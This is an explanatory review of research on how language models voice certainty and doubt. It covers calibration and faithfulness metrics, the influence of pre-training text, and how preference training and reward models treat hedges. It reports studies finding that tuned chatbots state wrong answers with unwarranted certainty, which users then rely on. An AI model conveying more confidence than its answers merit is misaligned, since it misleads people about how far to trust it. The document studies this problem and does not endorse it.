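# How language models learn to express certainty and doubt, and whether feedback generalises

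## What would it mean to learn when to hedge?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training determines how it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers contain claims, and often phrases like "probably", "I think", "certainly" or "I'm 80% sure" that show how committed the answer is to a claim. A reader who cannot check the claim has little else to go on. Training can change how a model uses these phrases, but it is an open question whether the model learns a general criterion for when a phrase applies or only adjusts to the cases on which somebody corrected it.

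Linguists call these phrases epistemic markers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people use them and contrasts "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" with "I am sure that you misunderstood this paragraph." The first contains a hedge, which weakens the speaker's commitment, and the second contains a certainty expression, which strengthens it. Some papers call these weakeners and strengtheners. A speaker can also give a figure or a level. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to write "61%" or "Medium" after its answer to an arithmetic problem. This is usually called verbalized confidence or, more plainly, stated confidence.

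Words convey probability imprecisely. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average near 42%. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as to be polite or to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong, and they hedge more with a manager or a teacher. The human writing that a model learns from contains all of these hedges, with no labels to show which ones express doubt.

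Several kinds of training act on the phrases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and picks up the writers' habits of hedging along the way. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate labelled examples. Preference feedback relies on people, or a reward model that stands in for them, to judge which of several answers is better, and makes answers of the preferred sort more likely. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs, for instance with a point for each correct answer, and raises the probability of outputs that score well. (Developers often use it to apply preference feedback, so the last two overlap.)

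### What a phrase can be right about

A confidence phrase can match how often the model's answers are correct, or it can match the model's internal confidence. The first kind of match is called calibration. Under the standard definition, which Lin and colleagues use, a model is calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the answers to which it assigns p are correct. For example, nine in ten of the answers marked "90%" should be right.

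The match with the model is faithfulness. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined it with two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging by the wording alone. Internal confidence comes from asking the model the same question 20 more times and counting the share of new answers that do not contradict the original one ("Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" do not contradict each other). The faithfulness of a response is then

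faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence| over its claims.

The score drops equally when a model hedges an answer that it gives every time and when it flatly asserts an answer that it gives half the time. Whether the answer is correct does not affect the score. Papers use different terms, though. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls much the same quantity "faithful calibration", while *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for a comparison with the true answer, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here.

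Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

To illustrate these measures, suppose a model answers ten questions. It writes "certainly" with five answers and "I think" with the other five, and readers take the phrases to mean 90% and 60% confidence.

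| Question | Phrase | Read as | Samples that agree, of 20 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | certainly | 90% | 20 | yes |
| 2 | certainly | 90% | 19 | yes |
| 3 | certainly | 90% | 19 | yes |
| 4 | certainly | 90% | 18 | yes |
| 5 | certainly | 90% | 19 | no |
| 6 | I think | 60% | 18 | yes |
| 7 | I think | 60% | 12 | yes |
| 8 | I think | 60% | 10 | no |
| 9 | I think | 60% | 8 | no |
| 10 | I think | 60% | 7 | no |

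Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Four of the five "certainly" answers are correct, so the gap between 90% confidence and 80% accuracy is 0.10. Two of the five "I think" answers are correct, which gives a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all the answers, without grouping them, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A correct "certainly" adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. A correct "I think" adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The ten values add up to 2.25, so the score is 0.225.

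AUROC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Faithfulness compares the "Read as" column with the samples. The gaps average 0.11, so the faithfulness score is 0.89. The largest gap is on question 6, where the model hedged an answer it gave 18 times out of 20.

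We can keep the answers the same and change only the phrases. One alternative is to attach "60%" to every answer. Another is to print the internal confidence, so that question 7 gets "60%" and question 10 gets "35%".

| Phrases | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| "60%" on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Internal confidence, printed | 0.15 | 0.162 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

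(The ECE in the bottom row puts answers above and below 75% into two groups. Other groupings would give other values, which is a known nuisance with this measure.)

The middle row has the best calibration but is useless to a reader, because the phrase never varies. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this case, a constant 0.6 on answers that are right 60% of the time, to argue that researchers have relied too heavily on calibration. The Brier score also rewards separation, so it penalises the constant phrase, but only by 0.015. The faithfulness score doesn't penalise it much either, because a middling number is never far from any internal confidence. A respectable average faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that the phrases vary with anything.

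When a model is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, withholding the doubtful answers also removes many correct ones. In a simulation by the same authors, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28% of them. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

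Those values come from numerical confidence signals, and the wording of ordinary answers can be a much weaker signal of whether they are correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. They did not ask the models to state their confidence. Raters coded each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, and the three-level code had an AUROC of 0.56. A hedge therefore carried some information, but not much. The code may have lost a little of the signal by putting "likely" in the same class as a plain statement.

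### The same wrong answer, nineteen times

Suppose question 5 asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers Sydney in 19 of 20 samples and writes "certainly". The answer is almost perfectly faithful by definition, because the wording conveys 0.90 and the internal confidence is 0.95, but it is wrong. Printing the internal confidence gave the best Brier score of the three in the example, 0.162, and more than half of that score came from this one answer. More faithful wording cannot remove this answer's contribution to the score.

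A single error is consistent with calibration, since one in twenty answers marked "95%" should be wrong. The conflict between faithfulness and calibration appears over many questions. If a model repeats its answer 19 times in 20 on each of a hundred questions, but only 60 of those answers are correct, no wording can be both faithful and calibrated, because the faithful wording is "certainly" for all hundred and the calibrated wording is something like "60%".

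Yona and colleagues (2024) prefer faithfulness to calibration for two reasons. First, calibration requires a model to tell its true claims from its false ones, and a model that can't do this can be calibrated only by hedging everything equally. Second, calibrated wording can misrepresent the model. They imagine a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums and repeats them consistently. To be calibrated, it would have to write "I think, but I'm really not sure" about a claim on which its outputs never vary. The 2026 paper describes the remaining errors as "honest mistakes" that can be fixed only by giving the model more knowledge.

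This is a reasonable training target because internal confidence can be measured without an answer key. It is less useful to someone who reads "certainly, Sydney" and wants to know about Australia. Knowing that the model answers consistently helps that reader only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be true. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in eight of ten samples and so is assigned a confidence of 0.8. The disagreement between the two standards depends largely on how common such consistent errors are.

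Such errors are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when 15 random samples and the model's default answer all mean the same thing and are all wrong. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but their self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Step-by-step reasoning also seems to make the remaining errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so this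 result does not show that confident errors become more frequent overall.

### Four things that training might instil

Suppose training has worked by the usual measures, and the model's expressions of certainty and doubt now match its accuracy on the questions at hand. The model could have learned at least four different things that would produce this match.

The model may only imitate wording. Certain phrases go with certain kinds of sentence in the training text, and the model reproduces the association. An unusually clean illustration comes from Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, who trained a small model on nothing but Classical Chinese. It produced phrases of ignorance on 8.3% of familiar prompts and 3.5% of unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what doubt would predict. In the old texts a minister says "this foolish minister does not know"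 and then answers in detail, and the model had the formula without the ignorance. (They call the result suggestive, since it rests on successive snapshots of one training run.)

Or the model may learn how often it gets each kind of question right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, compare this to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results, and call it third-person metacognition. With some training sets, a model could fit the labels perfectly this way. Lin and colleagues, for instance, labelled each example with GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem, so "10 × 10 = 100" could carry a low confidence merely because GPT-3 often got two-digit multiplication wrong.

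A third possibility is a report of output consistency, which Yax and colleagues call first-person metacognition. For multiple-choice questions, they define consistency as 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 0 when the options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model puts 95% on one wrong option out of four and spreads the rest evenly, its consistency is 0.82, but its accuracy, which they define as the probability on the correct option, is below 0.02. Such a report needs no knowledge of the topic, so it should carry over to any question.

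The most useful thing for a model to learn would be error detection, which requires some signal that an answer is wrong even though the model would give it again. That signal may not exist. Yax and colleagues argue that the training text contains falsehoods, that a model can absorb a falsehood as firmly as a truth, and that the two may then be indistinguishable within the model. Other researchers hold that models do encode truth and that nobody has yet found a good enough way to read it out. Yona and colleagues report this view in their 2026 paper but doubt it.

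Data from Tan and colleagues bear on this question but do not settle it. On self-consistent errors, a detector that measures the spread of samples had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, roughly as expected. A probe, meaning a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, reached 0.75 to 0.86, so the activations contain information beyond how much the samples agree. But the probe was trained on questions from the same dataset, and it may have learned which kinds of questions the model tends to get wrong. Probes trained on a different dataset scored 0.69 to 0.79, still well above chance. A classifier attached to the model may therefore be detecting some actual errors, but these results do not show whether the model could express the same signal in words.

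The four make different predictions once the questions change.

| What the model acquired | New topics | Questions become harder or easier | Errors the model makes consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of wording | Phrases follow the usual tone of writing on the topic | Little change, unless the wording of the questions changes too | Same phrases as for correct answers to similar questions |
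| Track record | Unreliable; confidence follows whichever familiar kind of question looks closest | Stays at the old level, unless something visible marks the difficulty, such as longer numbers | Low confidence on kinds of question that training covered, unreliable elsewhere |
| Report of output consistency | Carries over, as far as agreement predicts accuracy there | Falls as samples scatter, rises as they converge | High confidence everywhere |
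| Error detection | Carries over | Follows accuracy | Low confidence, although the samples agree |

Lin and colleagues built a shift in difficulty into their test. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the types of problem used for training and 65% on one of the test sets. A model that had only learned to sound doubtful about arithmetic would be much too doubtful on that test set.

### Why familiar questions cannot tell them apart

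On questions like those in training, the four tend to give the same output. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about the capitals of large countries and 50 about the screenwriters of obscure films, and gets 45 of the capitals and 15 of the screenwriters right. A rule based only on the topic, which assigns "90%" to every capital and "30%" to every screenwriter, would have an ECE of exactly 0 and an AUROC of 0.81, towards the top of the published range.

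Learning from a track record produces this rule directly. Imitation produces something close to it if people state capitals flatly but add "possibly" when writing about forgotten screenwriters. Reporting consistency does too, because samples agree on well-known facts and vary on obscure ones. Perfect error detection would have an AUROC of 1, but a detector that works only some of the time could also score 0.81. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues warn that a model which has learned to hedge whenever a rare name appears in the question can be mistaken for one that responds to its own state.

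An experimenter has to separate the cues by using well-known facts that the model gets wrong, or obscure ones that it gets right, because the cues would still move together in more questions of the same two kinds. Imitation and track records should work less well on new topics, but a consistency report and error detection would still look alike there. Only consistent errors separate those two. The errors have to come from topics far from the training questions, because near them a track record can also assign low confidence to an answer that never varies. The four can also coexist in one model. Yax and colleagues found signs of both a track record and a consistency signal in the models they trained, with the balance depending on how close a question was to the training data.

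## What do models learn about hedges from ordinary text?

A model is first exposed to hedges in pre-training, when it is trained only to predict the next token. At each position, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer used, and then adjusts the model to reduce it. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 forum replies about who wrote some forgotten film begin with "I think". If we treat the phrase as one token, the average loss at the start of these replies is lowest when the model gives "I think" a probability of 0.3, so training moves the model towards 0.3.

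Training moves a model towards the same figure whether it has learned who wrote the film or has never seen the credits. Each writer used "I think" because of what they remembered or to be polite, and the model has learned from far more documents than any of them had read.

Writers' habits also vary with the kind of text. Ulmer and colleagues counted numbers and epistemic markers in public text collections. They found the number 100 very often in newspaper articles, frequently in quotations from people claiming absolute certainty. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Markers common in these collections also tended to be common in the answers of six commercial models, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.53 (1 would mean the same order). The researchers could not establish whether the models had trained on these collections, so the correlation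 is only suggestive.

They also put 250 trivia questions to the six models while varying the roles. In one version the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, and another involved a citizen and a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in words or in figures, or not at all. In strict hierarchies such as citizen and monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. The questions were the same, so the change in wording did not come from a change in what the models knew. (A prompt that sets up a humble role invites humble wording, of course, and some of this is just the models following the prompt.)

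Learning to predict text could still indirectly link expressions of certainty and doubt to truth. Suppose writers are wrong more often when they hedge. A model that has stored the right answer will then predict their text best if it gives that answer more probability after "I'm certain it's" than after "maybe it's".

### Certainty phrases in the prompt

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested for this pattern in *Navigating the Grey Area* and found the reverse. Their main model was davinci, the original GPT-3, which is now dated but suits this question well because it had only been pre-trained.

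Researchers collected 50 openings for an answer, such as "I think it's", "We know it's" and "Wikipedia says it's", and added each one to trivia questions. The model then continued text such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". Three question sets had 200 questions each, and a fourth had 53 questions about capital cities. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared within the next ten tokens.

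Davinci was right 47% of the time after weakeners and 40% of the time after strengtheners. On TriviaQA, one of the question sets, "I'm certain it's" gave 42% accuracy and "I would need to double check but maybe it's" gave 56%. A plain prompt with no such phrase gave 63%, so most of the phrases lowered accuracy. When the prompt's opening stated confidence as a percentage, accuracy usually peaked at claims of 70% to 90% and similarly fell at 100%.

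To explain this, Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a large public collection of pre-training text. The section contains technical questions and answers that people have posted. The first and third rows below are their totals, and the other two leave out the most frequent phrase of each kind.

| Occurrences per million words | In questions | In answers |
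|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 222 | 436 |
| Hedges, without "I think" | 60 | 134 |
| Certainty expressions | 280 | 104 |
| Certainty expressions, without "I know" | 35 | 35 |

People who need help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who can help write "I think you meant to write...". On this account, expressing certainty makes a prompt resemble a post by someone who doesn't know the answer. Similarly, "100%" rarely expresses complete certainty. In a sample of 100 uses, only three did, while 44 came with a negation, half of those to express doubt ("I'm not 100% sure").

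The table supports the part of this explanation about hedges better than the part about certainty. Hedges are about twice as common in answers as in questions, whether or not "I think" is counted. Expressions of certainty are more common in questions only because of "I know", and without it they are equally common in both. The table only reports counts, and nobody trained a model on text with different patterns to see whether the effect went away.

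Particular wordings also account for much of the drop. Factive verbs such as "know" and "realize" presuppose that whatever follows is true, and nearly all of them were among the strengtheners. "We realize it's" brought accuracy on capital cities down to 14%, while many other openings reached 100%. The phrase is an odd way to begin a quiz answer, and is probably followed more naturally by "difficult" than by "Paris". Some of the best weakeners were attributions such as "Online says it's", which are hedges only in a loose sense. On a set of *Jeopardy!* questions, the best opening was "It must be", a strengthener.

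The gap was smaller in GPT-4, a stronger model, which scored 82% with hedges and 79% with boosters (strengtheners like "undoubtedly"). *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025), a partial replication, found no such gap. It tested two certainty expressions and two hedges on about 2,000 questions with text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model. Accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 36.7% on one set of questions and from 54.2% to 58.3% on the other. The phrase with the lowest accuracy in both sets was a hedge, "I would need to double check but maybe it is", which is almost identical to one of the better openings for davinci. The certainty expressions sometimes led the model to write something other than an answer, such as "It must be impossible to answer this question without more information."

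Some newer evidence suggests that "100%" has an unusual effect. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested whether models can confirm that a person holds a stated belief. When the belief was phrased with "am X% confident", the five largest models were at least 73% accurate from 0% to 80%. At 100%, their accuracy fell by 18–48% on false claims and by less than 5% on true ones. The paper presents this as consistent with the 2023 result. But davinci lost accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, whereas these models lost much accuracy only on false claims, so the cause may well be different.

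Together, these experiments make it likely that an opening phrase changes what follows because of what usually appears around it in text. They give little reason to think that davinci associated "I'm certain" with a correct answer following.

### Reading "likely" as a number

Current models are fairly good at judging what people mean by "likely", but using the word for answers that are likely to be correct is a separate ability.

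Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-5.5, to rate eleven expressions of probability from 0 to 100, ten times each. They compared the ratings with norms from a review of 20 studies of human readers. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models rated the other expressions as somewhat more probable than people do. The widest gap was on "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people, which is also the word people disagree on most among themselves.

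The models also treated "likely" and "unlikely" more like exact opposites than people do. The probabilities given to two exact opposites would add up to 100%. People's add up to 85%, and the models' to about 96%.

Mayank Kejriwal, a co-author of another comparison, published in *npj Complexity*, puts more weight on the differences. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) gives the illustrative example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% when a reader assumes closer to 65%. His team found that models and people agreed on extremes such as "impossible" but diverged sharply on words like "maybe". The models' estimates often shifted when the prompt changed from English to Chinese, and often became more rigid when "he" became "she". Kejriwal suggests that models may be averaging over conflicting uses of a word in their training data, whereas people rely on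 context and experience. In both accounts, a model's "likely" corresponds to a higher probability than a human reader would assume.

A reader also has to separate the speaker's confidence from his own opinion. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested this with sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how probable Sonia thinks rain is. When nobody could check the statement, seven of ten models matched the most common human readings better than the average individual among 94 participants did. Belem and colleagues then used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The correct reading of "unlikely" should not depend on whether Sonia is right. Yet the six best models gave probabilities that were on average 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones,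 and for "possible" the difference was nearly 50 points. The difference was much smaller for people.

So how likely a model judges a claim to be does affect how it interprets probability words, at least in a task where it should have no effect. This is mildly encouraging for training models to hedge, because there is already some connection between the words and the model's knowledge. But it also means that the number a model gives for a probability word may partly reflect its judgment of the claim.

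Petridis and colleagues suggest that the ability comes from pre-training text, because the same structure turns up in nearly every model, whatever its size or maker. Belem and colleagues call the origin unclear, but they found no similar tasks in the instruction-tuning and human-feedback datasets that are open to inspection, which also suggests pre-training. Both arguments proceed by elimination. Most of the models were chat models that had gone through later training, and neither study compared a model before and after it.

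Even when no facts are involved, a model can choose a word for one number and then interpret that word as a different number. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a fresh query what number that word represents. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the starting number, and Claude Opus 4.5's were within 6.6. Four small models were off by more than 26 points on average, which is worse than the 25 they could have achieved by answering "50" every time.

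To hedge its own answer appropriately, a model has to estimate how likely that answer is to be right, since nobody supplies the probability. Pre-training gives it plenty of practice at matching words to chances that other people describe, but no direct practice at matching them to its own reliability. Models' unprompted wording fits this account. In the test by Sadi and colleagues described earlier, hedges separated wrong answers from right ones only a little better than chance. When Zhou and colleagues tried to teach davinci to add such phrases from 50 examples, it barely beat guessing.

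### Tracing a confidence figure to its training texts

All of this work infers the influence of training text from its resemblance to the model's output. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace that influence directly. Their method, TracVC, works only on models with public training data, so they used the OLMo family and a version of Llama 3.1 whose post-training data (the data used after pre-training) are public. For each of about 4,800 questions, the method follows four steps.

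1. The model answers a question, such as who escaped from Alcatraz. A second prompt asks for the probability that the answer is correct, and the model writes a figure between 0.0 and 1.0.
2. A search engine finds ten training texts that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the confidence prompt and the figure. Xia and colleagues call these content-related and confidence-related texts. The ranking formula, BM25, rewards shared words and gives rare words more weight. They search pre-training and post-training data separately.
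3. For every retrieved text, they compute the gradient of the model's loss, which shows the direction in which a training step on that text would push the model. They do the same for the model's own exchange, consisting of question, answer, confidence prompt and figure. The influence of the text is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A value near 1 means that training on the text would also have made the exchange more probable, and a value near 0 means that the two have little to do with each other.
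4. They pair each content-related text with each confidence-related text, which makes 100 pairs per question, and count which of the two has the higher influence.

The final score is a ratio of wins over all questions:

ratio = pairs in which the content-related text wins / pairs in which the confidence-related text wins.

Above 1, texts about the topic matter more. Below 1, texts that merely talk about confidence or probability do.

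| Model | Pre-training texts | Post-training texts | Both | Content's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that models, and OLMo2-13B in particular, may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns of style because they have more capacity.

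The last column converts the ratios into percentages, which makes the contrast look smaller than 0.78 against 1.42. Confidence-related texts win 56% of pairs in the larger model and 41% in the smaller one. The gap is narrower for pre-training texts alone, because much of content's lead in OLMo2-7B comes from post-training texts. The claim about size also rests on a single 13-billion-parameter model.

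Later training had no consistent effect on the ratio. Preference training or reinforcement learning raised it for OLMo-7B and the Llama model, but not for the two OLMo2 models. These stages generally did not move a model's ratio across 1, which Xia and colleagues take as a hint that pre-training determines whether the ratio is above or below 1. This evidence is weak because they searched only post-training texts for this comparison.

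The inference that the models are imitating text has more serious problems. The search depends on shared words, so it will miss a passage in which somebody weighs the evidence and ends up unsure, unless the passage uses the right vocabulary. It will also find plenty of texts that contain "confidence" and "probability" but have nothing to do with doubting an answer. Twenty texts are also a tiny part of any training corpus. All the OLMo models share one index of pre-training data, built over a corpus called Dolma v1.7, which is a further weakness if the two generations did not train on exactly the same text.

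The influence score is an approximation too. Nobody removed a text and retrained the model to see whether its confidence changed, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such scores sometimes predict the effect of retraining poorly. Their results for OLMo2-13B also depend on how the scores are summarised. For more than half of the questions, the single most influential text was a confidence-related one from pre-training, but when they averaged over the ten texts of each kind, the content-related texts scored higher.

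They also ran the analysis with the model's stated confidence deleted from the exchange. The ratios hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They count this as robustness, which is fair if the aim is a stable score. But a score that is nearly the same whether or not the model has stated any confidence may mostly measure which training texts resemble the question and the prompt, and may do little to explain why the model wrote "0.9" instead of "0.4".

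Moreover, the model in these experiments is asked for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. A hedge in an ordinary answer has different sources. Millions of writers have used "probably" in sentences about films and capitals, but very few have answered a request for a numerical probability. Texts that mention confidence could easily matter more for the requested number than for "probably".

Even a perfect version of the ratio would not distinguish imitation from real doubt. A model that copied the usual tone of writing on a topic, or had learned how often it gets such questions right, could draw heavily on texts about the topic and score well above 1. A model with a real signal of its own errors would still have to learn how people express probabilities, and learning this from texts about probability, an obvious source, would lower its score. A sharper test would be to retrain a model without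 the confidence-related texts and check whether its confidence figures still separated right answers from wrong ones. Researchers use influence estimates largely to avoid that kind of retraining.

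## What do human ratings and right-or-wrong grading teach about hedging?

Pre-training teaches a model how people use "probably" and "certainly", but gives it little reason to keep "certainly" for correct answers. Later feedback could provide that reason. Developers mostly have people compare answers and pick the better one, or have a grader check each answer against a key. Both kinds of feedback affect hedging, though neither is designed to teach it.

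### How a slight preference becomes a habit

For the first kind, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a rater will choose. It gives each answer a numerical score R. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the gap in scores into the probability that a rater makes this choice. In the next stage, the language model trains to produce answers with high scores.

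Suppose two answers are identical except that one starts with "I think", and raters pick the plain one 54 times out of 100. A reward model trained on these choices has the lowest loss when it scores the plain answer log(54/46), or about 0.16, higher. The raters may have no view about hedges and prefer the plain answer only because it sounds slightly more competent.

The next stage can enlarge this gap. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β) and rescales. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.16 makes the odds of the plain version five times higher, so a model that hedged half the time would now hedge in about one answer in six. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a preference too weak for any single rater to notice can visibly change how a model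 talks.

*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, claims that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, and often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged one that is accurate. The paper doesn't measure this preference, and others who have measured it found a much weaker one.

### Chatbots, raters and users in 2023

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the preference at several stages of training. They began with nine chat models from 2023, three each from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. These models are long out of date, so their rates are only of historical interest. Each model answered 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test, under 49 prompts, making 125,244 queries in all. One prompt contained only the question, 8 asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked for some expression of certainty,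 and 16 asked for both.

When given only the question, the models used an epistemic marker in 5% of answers. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and an explicit request for markers raised it to 65%. Excluding the question-only prompt, 20% of answers contained a certainty expression and 14% a hedge, and six of the nine models used significantly more certainty expressions than hedges. Answers with a certainty expression were wrong almost half the time, though they were correct more often than hedged answers (53% compared with 32%, where guessing would give 25%).

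Newer models may hedge more often, but the two studies do not establish a trend because they used different kinds of questions. The five open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged without being asked, though on open-ended questions. A multiple-choice prompt ending in "Answer:" invites a single letter.

A model that drops its hedges sounds certain to its users. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with the opening words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time, whether it opened with an expression of certainty or a plain "The answer is...". When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

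Misplaced certainty also did lasting harm. In a longer game with feedback after each round, one group saw five confidently worded errors in the first 20 rounds. It averaged only 86% in the rounds where the wording matched the truth. A group that instead saw five needlessly hedged correct answers recovered fully and averaged 98%.

To find where the overconfidence came from, the researchers compared models at different stages of training. GPT-3 models that had only been through pre-training or supervised fine-tuning produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained on human feedback produced more expressions of certainty than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, but the chat model had been through both supervised fine-tuning and training on human feedback, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

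They also used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score 183 short exchanges. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, certainty expressions 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Finally, they searched the four preference datasets used to train this reward model.

| Share of texts containing | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Certainty expressions | 2.72% | 2.95% |

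One study concludes that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

This fits the reward model's low scores for hedges, but it doesn't obviously explain why tuned models wrote so many expressions of certainty, which the reward model scored well below plain statements. One plausible reason is that most of the prompts asked for a marker of some kind, and hedges scored lowest among the markers.

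The dataset counts are also weak evidence about raters. The two texts in a pair differ in much more than their hedges. If writers hedge more when their answers are poor, rejected texts would contain more hedges even if raters ignored wording. One of the four datasets is synthetic, judging by its name, so humans may not have made all of the choices.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

A cleaner test compares plain and hedged versions of the same answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", for both correct and incorrect X. They tested the OpenAssistant model, here called DeBERTa after its architecture, and four newer ones that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. They argue that a reward model competent at a task should rank the plain correct answer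 first, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer.

Adding the hedge to correct answers cut the reward models' accuracy at scoring them above wrong ones by 22.6 points on average. The loss was 9 points for the old model and between 23 and 31 points for the newer ones. (The old model was much less accurate to begin with, so it had less to lose.)

The table gives the results on MMLU. The figure after each arrow is from the same model after a correction described below.

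| Reward model | Wrong answer: hedged version scores higher | Correct answer, model ranks the question correctly: plain version scores higher | Correct answer, model ranks the question wrongly: plain version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 58.3% | 48.6% → 39.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% → 82.9% | 99.5% → 62.7% | 95.4% → 41.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% → 69.7% | 99.8% → 69.6% | 98.7% → 49.7% |
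| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% → 80.4% | 95.8% → 75.1% | 82.3% → 40.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% → 47.1% | 99.7% → 65.4% | 98.6% → 33.7% |

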